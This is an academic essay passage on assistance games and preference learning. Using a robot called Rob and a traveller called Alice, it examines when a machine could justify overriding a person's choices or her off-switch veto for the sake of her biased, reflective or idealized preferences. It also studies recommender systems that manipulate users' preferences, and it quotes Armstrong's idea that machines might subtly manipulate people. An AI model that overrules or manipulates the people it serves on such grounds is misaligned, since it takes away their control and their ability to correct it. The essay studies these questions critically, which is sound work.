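Proponents of assistance games do not claim that behaviour alone reveals what people want. Russell's third principle makes behaviour the machine's evidence about human preferences, but he also expects machines to have a good deal of information about how people think. His example in *Human Compatible* is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. Lee played one or more moves that guaranteed his defeat, and in some cases AlphaGo could detect this. The reasonable inference is that he wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead to find the right move, not that he wanted to lose.

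Russell proposes that researchers learn enough about human cognition to "reverse-engineer" behaviour into the preferences beneath it, "to the extent that they exist". People already do some of this, which he takes as a sign that it is possible. A child can use its own mind to simulate its mother's, reasoning that if it wanted a certain thing, it would do what she is doing, so she must want that thing. Machines cannot simulate people in this way, and Russell thinks it unlikely that they will soon have a complete model of human cognition, so he recommends studying the main ways people depart from rationality, one at a time. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he lists "inverting human cognition" as work for AI researchers, cognitive scientists and psychologists.

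People consider only some of the actions open to them. While Russell is writing a sentence, he does not consider burning down his house for the insurance money. A machine that treated every unconsidered option as one he had rejected would draw false conclusions about his preferences. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, which found that mistakes about which options a person is considering are catastrophic in some cases.

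Emotion can also make people act against their preferences. In Russell's example, a frustrated woman called Harriet slaps a ten-year-old and regrets it at once. A machine should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, not to a wish to hurt the child. But emotions can be evidence of what people want. If Harriet gets angry when the child refuses to do her homework, the anger may show how much Harriet wants her to do well. Russell hopes that even rudimentary models of emotion would prevent the worst misreadings.

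These examples are convincing, and each contains information that the hotel case lacks. Go has rules that define winning, and Lee had spent his career winning. If he had wanted to lose, that record would make him very bad at his profession, so a machine that assumes he is roughly competent can dismiss the idea. Harriet's regret comes moments after the slap and contradicts it. Alice, by contrast, has only ever refused hotels, and nothing outside her own preferences defines a good price for a night's sleep.

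Russell recognizes that different preferences can look alike. In his example, Alice may care a great deal about Bob but also envy him, or she may care about him only a little and feel no envy. He says it is hard to tell the two cases apart. He also considers the possibility of a machine that gives no weight to envy. Such a machine would do much more for Bob in the first case than in the second.

A note in the same book shows what happens if a machine rules out a person's true preferences. Robbie, a robot, is sure that a paperclip is worth at least 25 cents to Harriet and a staple at most 75 cents. He offers her four paperclips for a staple, and she refuses. Her refusal would be rational if a paperclip were worth only 10 cents to her, but Robbie has excluded that value, so he decides that she has made a mistake. The mistake would be smallest if a paperclip were worth exactly 25 cents to her,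 so he becomes more certain of that figure each time she refuses.

Robbie can avoid this by starting with beliefs that exclude no price. But if a designer treats human errors the same way and excludes no planner, then by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem the data fit every possible preference. A range of human models broad enough to be sure of including the real person is too broad for behaviour to identify her, and a narrower range may leave her out.

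### Normative assumptions and who supplies them

Armstrong and Mindermann see some hope of solving the problem, because people constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Since their theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share premises that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these premises normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to separate bias from preference.

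Speech is the most obvious further evidence, and a few sentences can raise q further than any number of yeses and noes could. Suppose Alice refuses a hotel and says the next morning, "I wish I'd taken it." Rob assumes that a biased Alice is nine times as likely to say this as a rational one. If q starts at 0.5, one such remark raises it to 0.9, where booking becomes as good as asking, and a second raises it to about 0.99.

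However, the factor of nine is a normative assumption. By morning the money is safely in Alice's account and she is tired from a bad night, so perhaps she now cares too little about the price. If Rob trusts her evening judgement more than her morning judgement, he should treat the remark as the error. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is a kind of action, and a planner can produce misleading remarks as easily as misleading refusals. Similarly, Harriet's regret shows that she wanted not to slap the child only if a person's calmer judgement is a better guide to her preferences than her anger. Nearly everyone believes this, but they did not infer it from Harriet's behaviour.

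Psychologists can supply part of what Rob needs by showing that Alice accepts a room when he mentions sleep and refuses it when he mentions the price. If the wording is irrelevant to what she wants, at least one of those answers must be wrong, but the experiment does not show which. A psychologist who says that the refusal is the mistake has added a view about how much sleep should matter to her.

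Designers could add such views themselves, but this is hard to reconcile with Russell's aim that machines learn the preferences of the people they serve, not those of their builders. He objects similarly to "nudges", which arrange people's options to steer them towards supposedly better choices. Each nudge depends on someone's definition of a better life, and he thinks this goes against letting people decide for themselves what they want.

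Another possibility is to rely on judgements that most people share. The assumption that professional players want to win is far weaker than the assumption that people are nearly rational, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Nobody can verify it from behaviour alone, but people can at least check it against one another's opinions. That works less well where opinions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two sensible friends of Alice could easily disagree about whether she is too stingy to pay for a decent room or just careful with money.

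Asking Alice may not settle the matter, even though Rob is trying to serve her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting a person's own assessment of her rationality, because people are partly blind to their own biases and what they say about their values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. If Rob asks Alice whether she is too careful with money, her answer may depend on whether he has just mentioned her tiredness or her rent.

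## Learning what people want their preferences to be

Rob could also ask Alice how much she wants the price of a room to influence her. Her answer would express a meta-preference, which is a preference about her own preferences or about how they should be formed, weighed or inferred. Some researchers hope that meta-preferences can supply the normative assumptions that behaviour doesn't, so that those assumptions come from the person herself instead of a designer.

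### Three kinds of meta-preference

Some meta-preferences are about having or lacking a desire. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants to be free of the craving. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. A willing addict might take the same drug equally often and be glad of his craving. An observer who recorded only their drug use could not tell them apart.

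Other meta-preferences are about which choices should count for more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. (Micah Carroll, who led this work, is not the podcast host Sean Carroll.)

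A person may also care how a machine infers her preferences. Alice might want Rob to rely on what she tells him and ignore her browsing history, and a philosopher might want a machine to favour simple principles when it works out her values.

Meta-preferences could help Rob tell apart the two Alices who give identical answers about hotels. The biased Alice might say that she flinches at prices and wishes Rob would ignore it. The rational Alice, who values every hotel at 50 less, has no such mistake to disown. If Rob assumes that an impulse is an error when the person disowns it, he can treat the biased Alice's remark as a reason to book. This is still a normative assumption, but it covers many biases at once, and Alice decides which of her impulses it applies to.

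But people also disown real preferences. The rational Alice might wish that she enjoyed hotels as much as her friends do. If Rob took this as a sign of bias and booked every night, she would lose 40 on average, because wishing to enjoy hotels doesn't make her enjoy them. Rob therefore has to work out whether the preference she disowns is a mistake or a real taste she wishes she didn't have.

Meta-preferences can also affect deference directly. Suppose the biased Alice wants the last word on her bookings even when she is wrong. Apart from that wish, booking without asking is worth 4.5 more to her than deferring. If having the last word is worth more than 4.5 to her each time, Rob should defer even if he fully understands her bias. She could instead tell him in advance to ignore her refusals when she is tired, and he would then be following her instructions when he overruled her.

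Both cases weaken the objection's claim that a machine that knows about a person's bias has a reason to bypass her against her wishes. But they depend on Rob inferring Alice's meta-preferences correctly. If making the final decision is worth 5 to Alice and Rob thinks it is worth 4, he will book without asking.

### Armstrong's research agenda

The most detailed plan for using meta-preferences comes from Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove the theorem that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine does most of the inferring of preferences, but people have to build in the right assumptions.

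Armstrong still accepts the theorem, so he looks for preferences in people's mental models instead of their behaviour. He starts with partial preferences, in which a person imagines two situations that differ in one respect and prefers one of them. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption.

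The machine would combine them into a single utility function for one person at roughly one time, as follows:

1. It identifies her partial preferences and how strongly she holds each one. Most of them are not in her mind at any given moment, so it also works out how she would answer short hypothetical questions. Long or leading questions could create preferences that she did not have before.
2. It groups similar partial preferences and extends them to situations she has not considered. It gives less weight to her views about very unfamiliar situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious.
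3. It puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights.
4. It combines her meta-preferences in the same way and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to.
5. If she has views about the procedure itself, such as a wish to give simple principles extra weight, it adjusts the procedure accordingly.

Armstrong expects the addition in step 3 to resolve most conflicts by compromise, because preferences are rarely completely opposed. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games. A meta-preference does not automatically override other preferences. For example, a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

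Suppose Alice's wish for a good night's sleep counts 6 in favour of a hotel and her dislike of the price counts 9 against it. The total is −3, so Rob leaves her in the motel. But she also wants price to matter less to her. If that meta-preference halves the weight of price, the total becomes 1.5 and Rob books the hotel, but if it reduces the weight by only a quarter, the total is −0.75 and she stays in the motel.

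Armstrong acknowledges that there are many ways to carry out the synthesis and hopes that the choice between them won't matter much. This is more plausible for disasters than for everyday decisions like Alice's hotel. He imagines a machine that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people strongly prefer not to be totally lonely, so almost any reasonable weighting of their preferences would rule this out. But in Alice's case, how much weight the designer gives a meta-preference determines whether Rob overrules her.

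Much of the procedure also remains undeveloped. One reader of the agenda said that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to extend that preference to arbitrary physical systems, since he couldn't tell which were conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. He gave his approach at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing some ideas very useful for other methods.

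Russell and his co-authors do not appear to have adopted this agenda, and none of the assistance games described so far represents meta-preferences separately. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell and Hadfield-Menell, took another approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They penalized a recommender system for changing users' preferences outside a range they considered safe, such as the changes that would have happened without the system.

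*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticizes this approach because some users welcome how content changes them. It argues that a system must know a user's meta-preferences to distinguish welcome changes from manipulative ones.

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll, Russell, Dragan and colleagues list the lack of explicit meta-preferences as a limitation of their model, and say that including them may help to capture personal autonomy and which influences are legitimate. Russell and Dragan have therefore endorsed meta-preferences as a possible extension, but the full proposal is from Armstrong, who criticizes preference inference but is sympathetic to its aims.

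### Biased reports about oneself

Alice's view of her own preferences may be as unreliable as her choices. She may tell Rob she wants to worry less about money to sound generous. Armstrong himself says people's stated preferences are often dishonest.

In his agenda, what a person says is only evidence about her mental models. He would rely on it mainly where she is likely to describe them truthfully, and he would filter out some mistakes. For example, if she wants to date someone only because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy and respected, the machine should give weight to happiness and respect and steer her away from that person.

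Defenders can also reply that biased reports can still be useful, as long as they are biased for different reasons than choices are. Present bias, for example, should affect what Alice says in March about a trip in May less than it affects her choice of a hotel for tonight. If her reports and choices tend to err in different situations, Rob can trust them more when they agree, and investigate when they don't.

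This assumption is much weaker than near-rationality, and researchers could partly test it without knowing Alice's true preferences. They could ask her the same question in the morning and the evening, or change the order of the questions, and see whether her answer stays the same.

But a stable answer can still be wrong. Someone with anorexia may wish for years that she did not want to eat, and a machine that treated her hunger as the error would seriously harm her. Most people would say the wish is part of the illness. To reach that conclusion, the machine needs a normative assumption about which meta-preferences to trust, and her reports may not supply it.

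### Conflicting meta-preferences and the regress

Suppose Alice wants price to matter less to her but also wants to be thrifty, as her parents were. Rob could ask which of these meta-preferences she would rather act on. She might be torn about that as well, and he would then need to ask about her preferences at yet another level, where she could be torn again.

Armstrong's procedure starts with a default way of combining preferences. Each meta-preference, or preference about preferences, may refer only to preferences at lower levels. The machine combines the highest level by the default method, uses the result to adjust the next level down, and continues until it reaches ordinary preferences. The default stops a preference from strengthening itself. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it could otherwise keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong leaves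 some cases of self-reference unresolved, such as a preference for penalizing all simple meta-preferences.

The regress may also stop in practice because people have no opinions at the higher levels. Alice may have a view about her thrift, but she probably has no view about that view. Frankfurt argued that when a person commits herself decisively to one of her desires, no further question arises about whether she wants to want it.

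Carroll and colleagues summarize another reply, which the economist David George offered in 2001. He argued that most changes in preference happen at the first level, so a person's second-level preferences can provide a standard for judging those changes. A smoker may want a cigarette on Monday and not on Tuesday, but want to quit on both days. Even if his second-level preferences change too, they can still serve as a standard as long as they do not change in step with his cravings.

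These are good reasons to think that Rob could finish his calculation, but they do not show that the result would be right. If Alice has no further opinion about thrift, her conflict remains, and the default method, which a designer chose, decides it for her. Armstrong accepts this and says that the machine constructs the final utility function rather than discovering it. One reader pointed out that once designers have specified the procedure and the human model, the machine has no "actual preferences" left to check its conclusions against.

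People could still check the result by deciding whether they accept it. Armstrong expects this to be difficult, because if a machine tells someone what she really prefers, she will almost inevitably say no. He suggests involving people in the construction so that they are more willing to accept the outcome. He adds that designers confident that the result was safe might want the machine to subtly manipulate people towards it. Another reader objected that people who found out would trust the machine less. Manipulation would also make the check worthless, since Alice's acceptance would no longer be evidence that Rob had understood her.

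### When the machine changes the person

A machine can change people's preferences without any intent to manipulate them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how a recommender that learns from users' behaviour can also change what they want, then learn from the new behaviour that results, which may lead to a runaway feedback loop.

Carroll and colleagues developed a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary assistance game, the person's reward parameter θ stays fixed. In their model, θ stands for her whole cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each action by the machine can change both θ and the state of the world. An action may therefore be good according to her present reward function and bad according to a later one.

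In their main example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. By his original reward function, leaving him alone is worth 10 per step and showing him the theories is worth −100. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he values seeing more theories at 100 per step and being left alone at −100. The original Bob would not want to see this material even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

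Suppose the machine adds up Bob's rewards as he judges them at the time:

total = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

Here s is the state of the world, a is the machine's action, and θ is Bob's cognitive state at each step.

| Number of steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

With three or more steps, the machine does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after switching. If she can get a higher average reward in the long run after the switch than without it, a machine that has this objective and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to influence her.

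Making the machine plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. For example, a machine that plans only one step ahead might show a user clickbait, because clickbait gives her more immediate reward and the machine doesn't account for her later disillusionment.

The researchers compared eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
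|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can reward the machine for making her easier to satisfy |
| Hers at the end | It ignores what she wanted before the machine influenced her |
| Hers at the beginning | It can lock in views that she would have outgrown |
| The judgements she would have had without the machine | It gives up on helping her preferences improve beyond that, and can still reward bad influence |
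| Hers at each moment, provided that her preferences develop as they would have without the machine | It often leaves the machine nothing to do |
| Her current judgement of the next step only | It can reward clickbait and makes the machine less capable |
| One judgement selected as correct | Someone has to select it |
| Every judgement she could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than having no help | It may again permit only inaction |

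All eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or make the machine too cautious to be useful. The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. But Carroll and colleagues also assume that the machine knows every reward function a person could have and how its actions would change the one they have. A real machine would have to learn all this from people who make mistakes.

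Their most important example for meta-preferences is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or push her to exercise, which gives her energy. When she is tired, she does not want the trainer to push her, but when she has energy, she wants it to push her even on days when she is tired. The rewards and the effects of each action are exactly the same as in Bob's case, so no objective based only on them can treat the two cases differently. Yet many people would want the trainer to push Diana and would not want the system to convert Bob.

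Explicit meta-preferences could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Diana may have told the trainer last week that she wants to become someone who exercises, while Bob may have said that he never wants to become a conspiracy theorist. Such statements would add information that the reward functions lack, which is a strong argument for including meta-preferences.

However, the machine could change that information too. If Bob's conversion also makes him glad that he was converted, it has changed his meta-preferences along with his preferences. George's reply to the regress excludes this case.

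Armstrong tries to prevent this by relying on the person's views during a short period and removing any incentive for the machine to influence her answers. He recognizes that a short period gives too much weight to momentary urges, while a long one leaves more room for manipulation. Views recorded before the machine has any influence are safer from manipulation, but the person may hold some that she ought to outgrow. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns.

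A more cautious reply counts an influence as legitimate only if the person approves of it both before and after. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a test of this kind for nudges, and the last objective in the table generalizes it. The test protects Bob, because he objects beforehand. If we apply it only to what Diana wants at the time, it also stops the trainer from helping her, because she objects while she is tired. Her earlier request could justify an exception, but only if it should count for more than her current objection.

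Honouring that request also affects the off switch. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can credibly commit to a plan, assuming nobody can switch it off. If Diana can switch off her trainer in the evening, she can cancel what she arranged in the morning, but removing the switch would leave her no way to stop a trainer that misunderstood her.

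## Serving the preferences people would have on reflection

Some theorists think a machine should serve a person's idealized preferences, which are what she would want with better information, reasoning or reflection. Suppose Diana wants one thing when she is tired and another when she has energy. Her AI trainer would side with neither want and instead serve her idealized preferences. On this view, her biased choices were never the machine's target, so they are not evidence that it has the wrong one.

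### Russell's two films

In *Human Compatible*, Russell defines preferences with a thought experiment. A person watches two films, each showing a whole future life she might lead, in so much detail that watching is like living it. By this definition, she prefers whichever life she would choose after watching both. Nobody could do this, but Russell thinks a clear favourite would often emerge long before the films were complete.

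People's ordinary choices are an imperfect guide to the preferences they would have on reflection. Russell describes a school-leaver who has to choose between becoming a librarian and a coal miner. She doesn't know how much she would mind coal dust, she can't work out how she would make the best of either career, and she has doubts about the future of the local mine. Her answer is only indirect evidence of her preferences. People can also be wrong about their own preferences. Someone who has always avoided durian may love it when a friend slips some into her fruit salad, and a machine with information about her genes might have predicted this before she found out.

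The films therefore correct for a person's ignorance of what each future would be like and her limited ability to take it in. They don't change her tastes or morals, because the right answer depends on "who you are now". Russell denies that machines should look for one ideal set of preferences, and he thinks AI researchers should not decide what people ought to want.

This is a modest idealization, but it already makes Alice different from the person in the off-switch theorem, who knows what the hotel is worth to her when she answers. By Russell's definition, its worth depends on how Alice would compare a life in which she stays there with one in which she doesn't, after watching a film of each, and she has seen neither film when she answers Rob.

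It is also unclear whether seeing both films would remove her biases. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14 degrees for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. After both trials, the great majority chose to repeat the longer one. Kahneman thought this was because people mainly remember the worst moment and the last one, and the longer trial ended less painfully. He called their choice a mistake, though he also wrote that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want. Russell points out that people need not rank experiences by adding up their moments, and that the memory of one delightful day can sustain a person for years.

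These people had lived through both options, which is about as close to the films as an experiment can get, but that did not settle whether they chose badly. The forum post *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* raises the further difficulty that nobody could take in all the lives open to her, and even a computer would have to leave out some detail. Comparing two lives at a time makes the task smaller, but designers would still have to decide which details to omit.

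### Harsanyi, Railton and Yudkowsky

Russell borrows a principle called preference autonomy from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for her. Harsanyi meant her true preferences, which "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) distinguishes from the manifest preferences that show in her behaviour. True preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He wanted social policy to serve true preferences, but he excluded hostile ones such as sadism, envy and malice. That exclusion is a moral judgement rather than a correction of error, because a person may still be sadistic when she is calm and well informed.

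In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which in this case is clear fluids.

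Lonnie-Plus is thus an adviser, and Lonnie need not want the things that Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. For example, an Alice who knew everything about a city would not need a guidebook, but she would want the ordinary Alice to buy one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the most ambitious idealization in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a superintelligent machine acting for all of humanity. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes converged, and it would extrapolate and interpret people's wishes as they wanted it to. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B gives him what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond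 was.

Russell wants machines to serve the current preferences of the people now alive and to keep up as those preferences change. He thinks people in 2099 should be able to override preferences that people built into machines in 2019, if they decide to after due deliberation. His proposal does not include coherent extrapolated volition, which he mentions only in a note, for its use of the word "muddle" to cover people's uncertainty and inconsistency about what they want.

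Suppose Alice has just refused a hotel. Each account gives Rob a different question to answer about her refusal:

| Account | What Rob has to work out |
|---|---|
| Russell | Would Alice, as she is now, choose the life with this booking if she had experienced both lives? |
| Harsanyi | Would she accept if she knew all the relevant facts, thought carefully and were in a calm state of mind? |
| Railton | Would an Alice with full knowledge of herself and the hotel want the tired Alice to take it? |
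| Yudkowsky | Would wiser people, who had grown up further together, agree on what a machine should do here? |

The answers can differ. If Alice knew the motel was beside a motorway, she might take the hotel. If she also became as generous as she wishes she were, she might stay in the motel and give the difference to charity.

### Bias as a problem of evidence

A defender can now answer the objection with the following argument:

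1. A machine benefits a person to the extent that it satisfies her idealized preferences.
2. Her behaviour is evidence of those preferences, but they do not consist in it.
3. Systematic bias distorts her behaviour and leaves her idealized preferences as they were.
4. Bias therefore gives the machine worse evidence about its aim, but does not give it the wrong aim.

Critics cannot easily dismiss the appeal to reflective preferences, because to call Alice's refusals biased they have to compare them with some standard, and what she would want on reflection is the natural candidate.

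The second premise is hard to deny. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes informed preferences from the preferences people reveal in their behaviour, and notes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people face in real life. Alice will never face most of the choices that define her idealized preferences. Russell allows for hypothetical choices when he writes that a preference with no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice would probably be meaningless. But Rob can't observe hypothetical choices. He has to predict them, which requires both a model of Alice's present errors and a theory of how she would change if she learned more.

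He can test the theory for small idealizations by telling Alice about the motorway and asking her again. Nobody would need to know her true preferences to see whether the new fact changed her answer. No comparable test would show what she would want after growing up in a wiser society.

The conclusion is too strong even if all the premises are true. If Harsanyi's standard favours the hotel and Yudkowsky's favours the motel, Rob can't learn which standard to use from further evidence about Alice. Someone has to choose the standard, and that choice specifies the machine's aim. The argument turns part of the problem into one of evidence, but the choice of standard is the kind of normative assumption that can't be inferred from behaviour.

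### Whether there is a rational person underneath

The third premise assumes that if Rob removed every error from Alice's choices, a single consistent ranking would remain. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject this assumption in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016). They criticize economists who try to help biased people by working out what those people would choose without errors. They argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

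Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden use the example of a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. They see no reason why he must want the same thing whatever the layout, even if he had perfect information, memory, self-control and powers of reasoning. He may feel more like cake when he sees it first, and he could know this about himself, have every fact right and make no mistake in logic.

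Alice's answer, too, may depend on whether Rob mentions sleep or the price, even after he has corrected all her beliefs.

This threatens Russell's assumption that people care about what happens, in the sense of having roughly coherent and fairly stable preferences about the future. It is one of a few assumptions without which, he says, researchers "might as well go home".

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in "On the Econ Within" (2016) that economists can correct choices for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. Some mistakes are easy to identify without one. Bernard Williams, another philosopher, gave the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix petrol with tonic because he thinks the petrol is gin. He is making a mistake whatever the rest of his psychology is like. The reply is convincing for false beliefs but less convincing for framing effects,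 where a person may believe nothing false.

Russell is sure that people prefer to avoid extinction in the near future, but admits that matters become "much murkier" for the details of how they would like their lives to go. Idealized preferences are therefore a better guide to avoiding disasters than to making everyday choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further, concluding that preferences are too changeable and context-dependent to be the target for AI systems with a broad scope.

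If Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right about Alice, the objection from bias is also weaker, because it depends on the claim that a hotel could be worth 30 to her even though she refused it. If no fact determines which of her answers is correct, Rob cannot say that she lost 30 by refusing, so he cannot use that loss as a reason to overrule her. But he also has no standard by which to prove that he benefits her.

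### The fully informed self

Even if Alice does have idealized preferences, the first premise also requires that satisfying them is what benefits her. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned this in the 1990s.

In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), Sobel asks how one person could come to know all the lives she might lead. She would need to know what each life is like from the inside, and a description is not enough for that. Yet some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. An Amish woman who has never known another way of life has a kind of experience that someone who remembers living in a city cannot have. The adviser could perhaps live each life, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that she would then have a single stable point of view for comparing them. He also suggests that the adviser might see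 an ordinary life as most people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it was not worth continuing.

Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) questions whether the adviser would still be the same person in the relevant sense. How someone responds to information depends on her character, and a vast amount of information would change that character. Alice may therefore have no more reason to obey the adviser than a well-informed stranger.

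Russell's distinction between preference update and preference change clarifies this disagreement. In an update, a person learns more about what she already prefers, as when she tries durian. In a change, something other than evidence alters what she prefers, as drugs and brain surgery do in Russell's extreme examples. Defending idealized preferences requires that full information produce only updates, but Rosati's argument implies that much of the effect would be change. The philosopher Laurie Paul, who also used the durian example, argues that some experiences make it impossible to choose rationally by consulting one's present preferences. Russell cites her in a note, along with a reply by Richard Pettigrew.

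Defenders can answer Sobel by idealizing less. To decide about one hotel, Alice needs to know about the noise, the price and how she sleeps, not about every possible life. For larger questions, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested in "Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" (2013) that many extrapolated versions of a person could vote, like members of a parliament. Nearly all of them would presumably vote against human extinction. Yudkowsky's requirement that wishes converge has a similar effect. But if the versions disagree, the machine either does nothing or follows a voting rule that a designer chose.

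The answer to Rosati is that people already grant some authority to their better-informed selves. Alice wants the hotel because she wants a good night's sleep, so she would want Rob to tell her if it were noisy. Rosati accepts something like this in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), where she argues that an idealization has authority only if the person, thinking about it in ordinary good conditions, would find its results compelling as a guide to what to care about. A correction about noise meets this condition, but an idealization that gave Alice a different character might not. The condition also gives the ordinary Alice a say in which idealizations count.

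### Which Alice holds the switch

Whatever the right idealization is, only the actual Alice can press the off switch. Suppose that every hotel seems worse to her, by a fixed amount, than it would seem to the idealized Alice. This gap has the same effect on her answers as the biased thresholds of the earlier examples. It determines how many of her refusals the idealized Alice would reverse, and what an average refused hotel would be worth by the idealized standard:

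| Gap | Refusals to reverse, beliefs from −40 to 60 | Average worth of a refused hotel | Refusals to reverse, beliefs from −10 to 90 | Average worth of a refused hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −20 | 0% | −5 |
| 10 | 20% | −15 | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 33% | −10 | 67% | 5 |
| 40 | 50% | 0 | 80% | 15 |
| 50 | 56% | 5 | 83% | 20 |

Rob has a reason to overrule Alice once the hotels she refuses are worth more than zero on average. As with those thresholds, the gap must exceed 40 when he is unsure about the hotel, but only 10 when he is fairly confident it would suit her.

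A designer who chooses a more ambitious idealization is therefore likely to widen the gap and weaken Alice's veto. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain to a person why her extrapolated self wants something. If the distance is short, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, but if it is long, she would find the wish incomprehensible. She would then have every reason to press the switch, and a machine that served her extrapolated self would have every reason to ignore her.

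The problem is also wider than the one Neth identified, because Alice's answer can mislead Rob about what she would want on reflection even if he hears her perfectly and she sincerely reports what she wants now. If her current and reflective preferences differed at random for more than 1.2 per cent of hotels, Neth's calculation for the confident Rob would apply unchanged, and he would book without asking her.

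The idealized standard preserves a meaning for "benefit", but it gives the machine a more respectable reason to bypass the person it serves. Rob can overrule Alice on the grounds that he is doing what she would want on reflection. The same justification would be available if Rob were mistaken, and Alice could not refute it, because Rob's theory already predicts that she will disagree.

Rob could try to close the gap instead. Russell suggests that a tactful machine could alert people to preferences that rest on prejudice or fear of the unknown. He also mentions decision aids that highlight the long-term consequences of a choice and teach people to recognize them. If Rob's information about the motorway narrowed Alice's gap from 50 to 20, deferring to her would be worth 16 instead of 5.5. Booking without asking would still be worth 10, so telling her and then obeying her would be better by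 Rob's estimates.

People can also change over a longer period. Russell describes processes such as travel, introspection, and life in a community that explores many moral traditions. He calls them "preference-neutral", though he acknowledges that some would dispute the label. People enter them hoping for better preferences without knowing which way theirs will move. Such a process has an advantage over a simulated idealization because the actual Alice goes through it and still holds the switch at the end.

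Neither method works if Alice hears all the facts and still refuses. A machine could also steer her by choosing which facts to mention, so her agreement is good evidence of her reflective preferences only if the machine also told her the inconvenient facts.

### A wish to stay in charge

People's idealized preferences may include a wish to make their own decisions. Russell relies on this point when critics ask whether his approach would eliminate human autonomy. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says that people do not want to depend on machines so much that they lose their own abilities. A properly designed machine would take this into account and intervene only as far as their autonomy allowed. It might refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as a parent eventually refuses to tie a child's.

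In the example, the machine protects the person's autonomy by refusing her request for help, because it has inferred that in the long run she wants to be capable. She may well be glad of this later. But if a machine can refuse her requests for the sake of her autonomy, her preference for autonomy is not enough to keep her in control.

The wish also has to outweigh the value lost by obeying her, which depends on what Rob believes about the hotel. With a gap of 50, that loss is 4.5, as before, when his beliefs run from −40 to 60. When they run from −10 to 90, deferring is worth 28 and booking is worth 40, so the loss rises to 12. If the idealized Alice valued the last word at 10, Rob would obey her in the first case and overrule her in the second.

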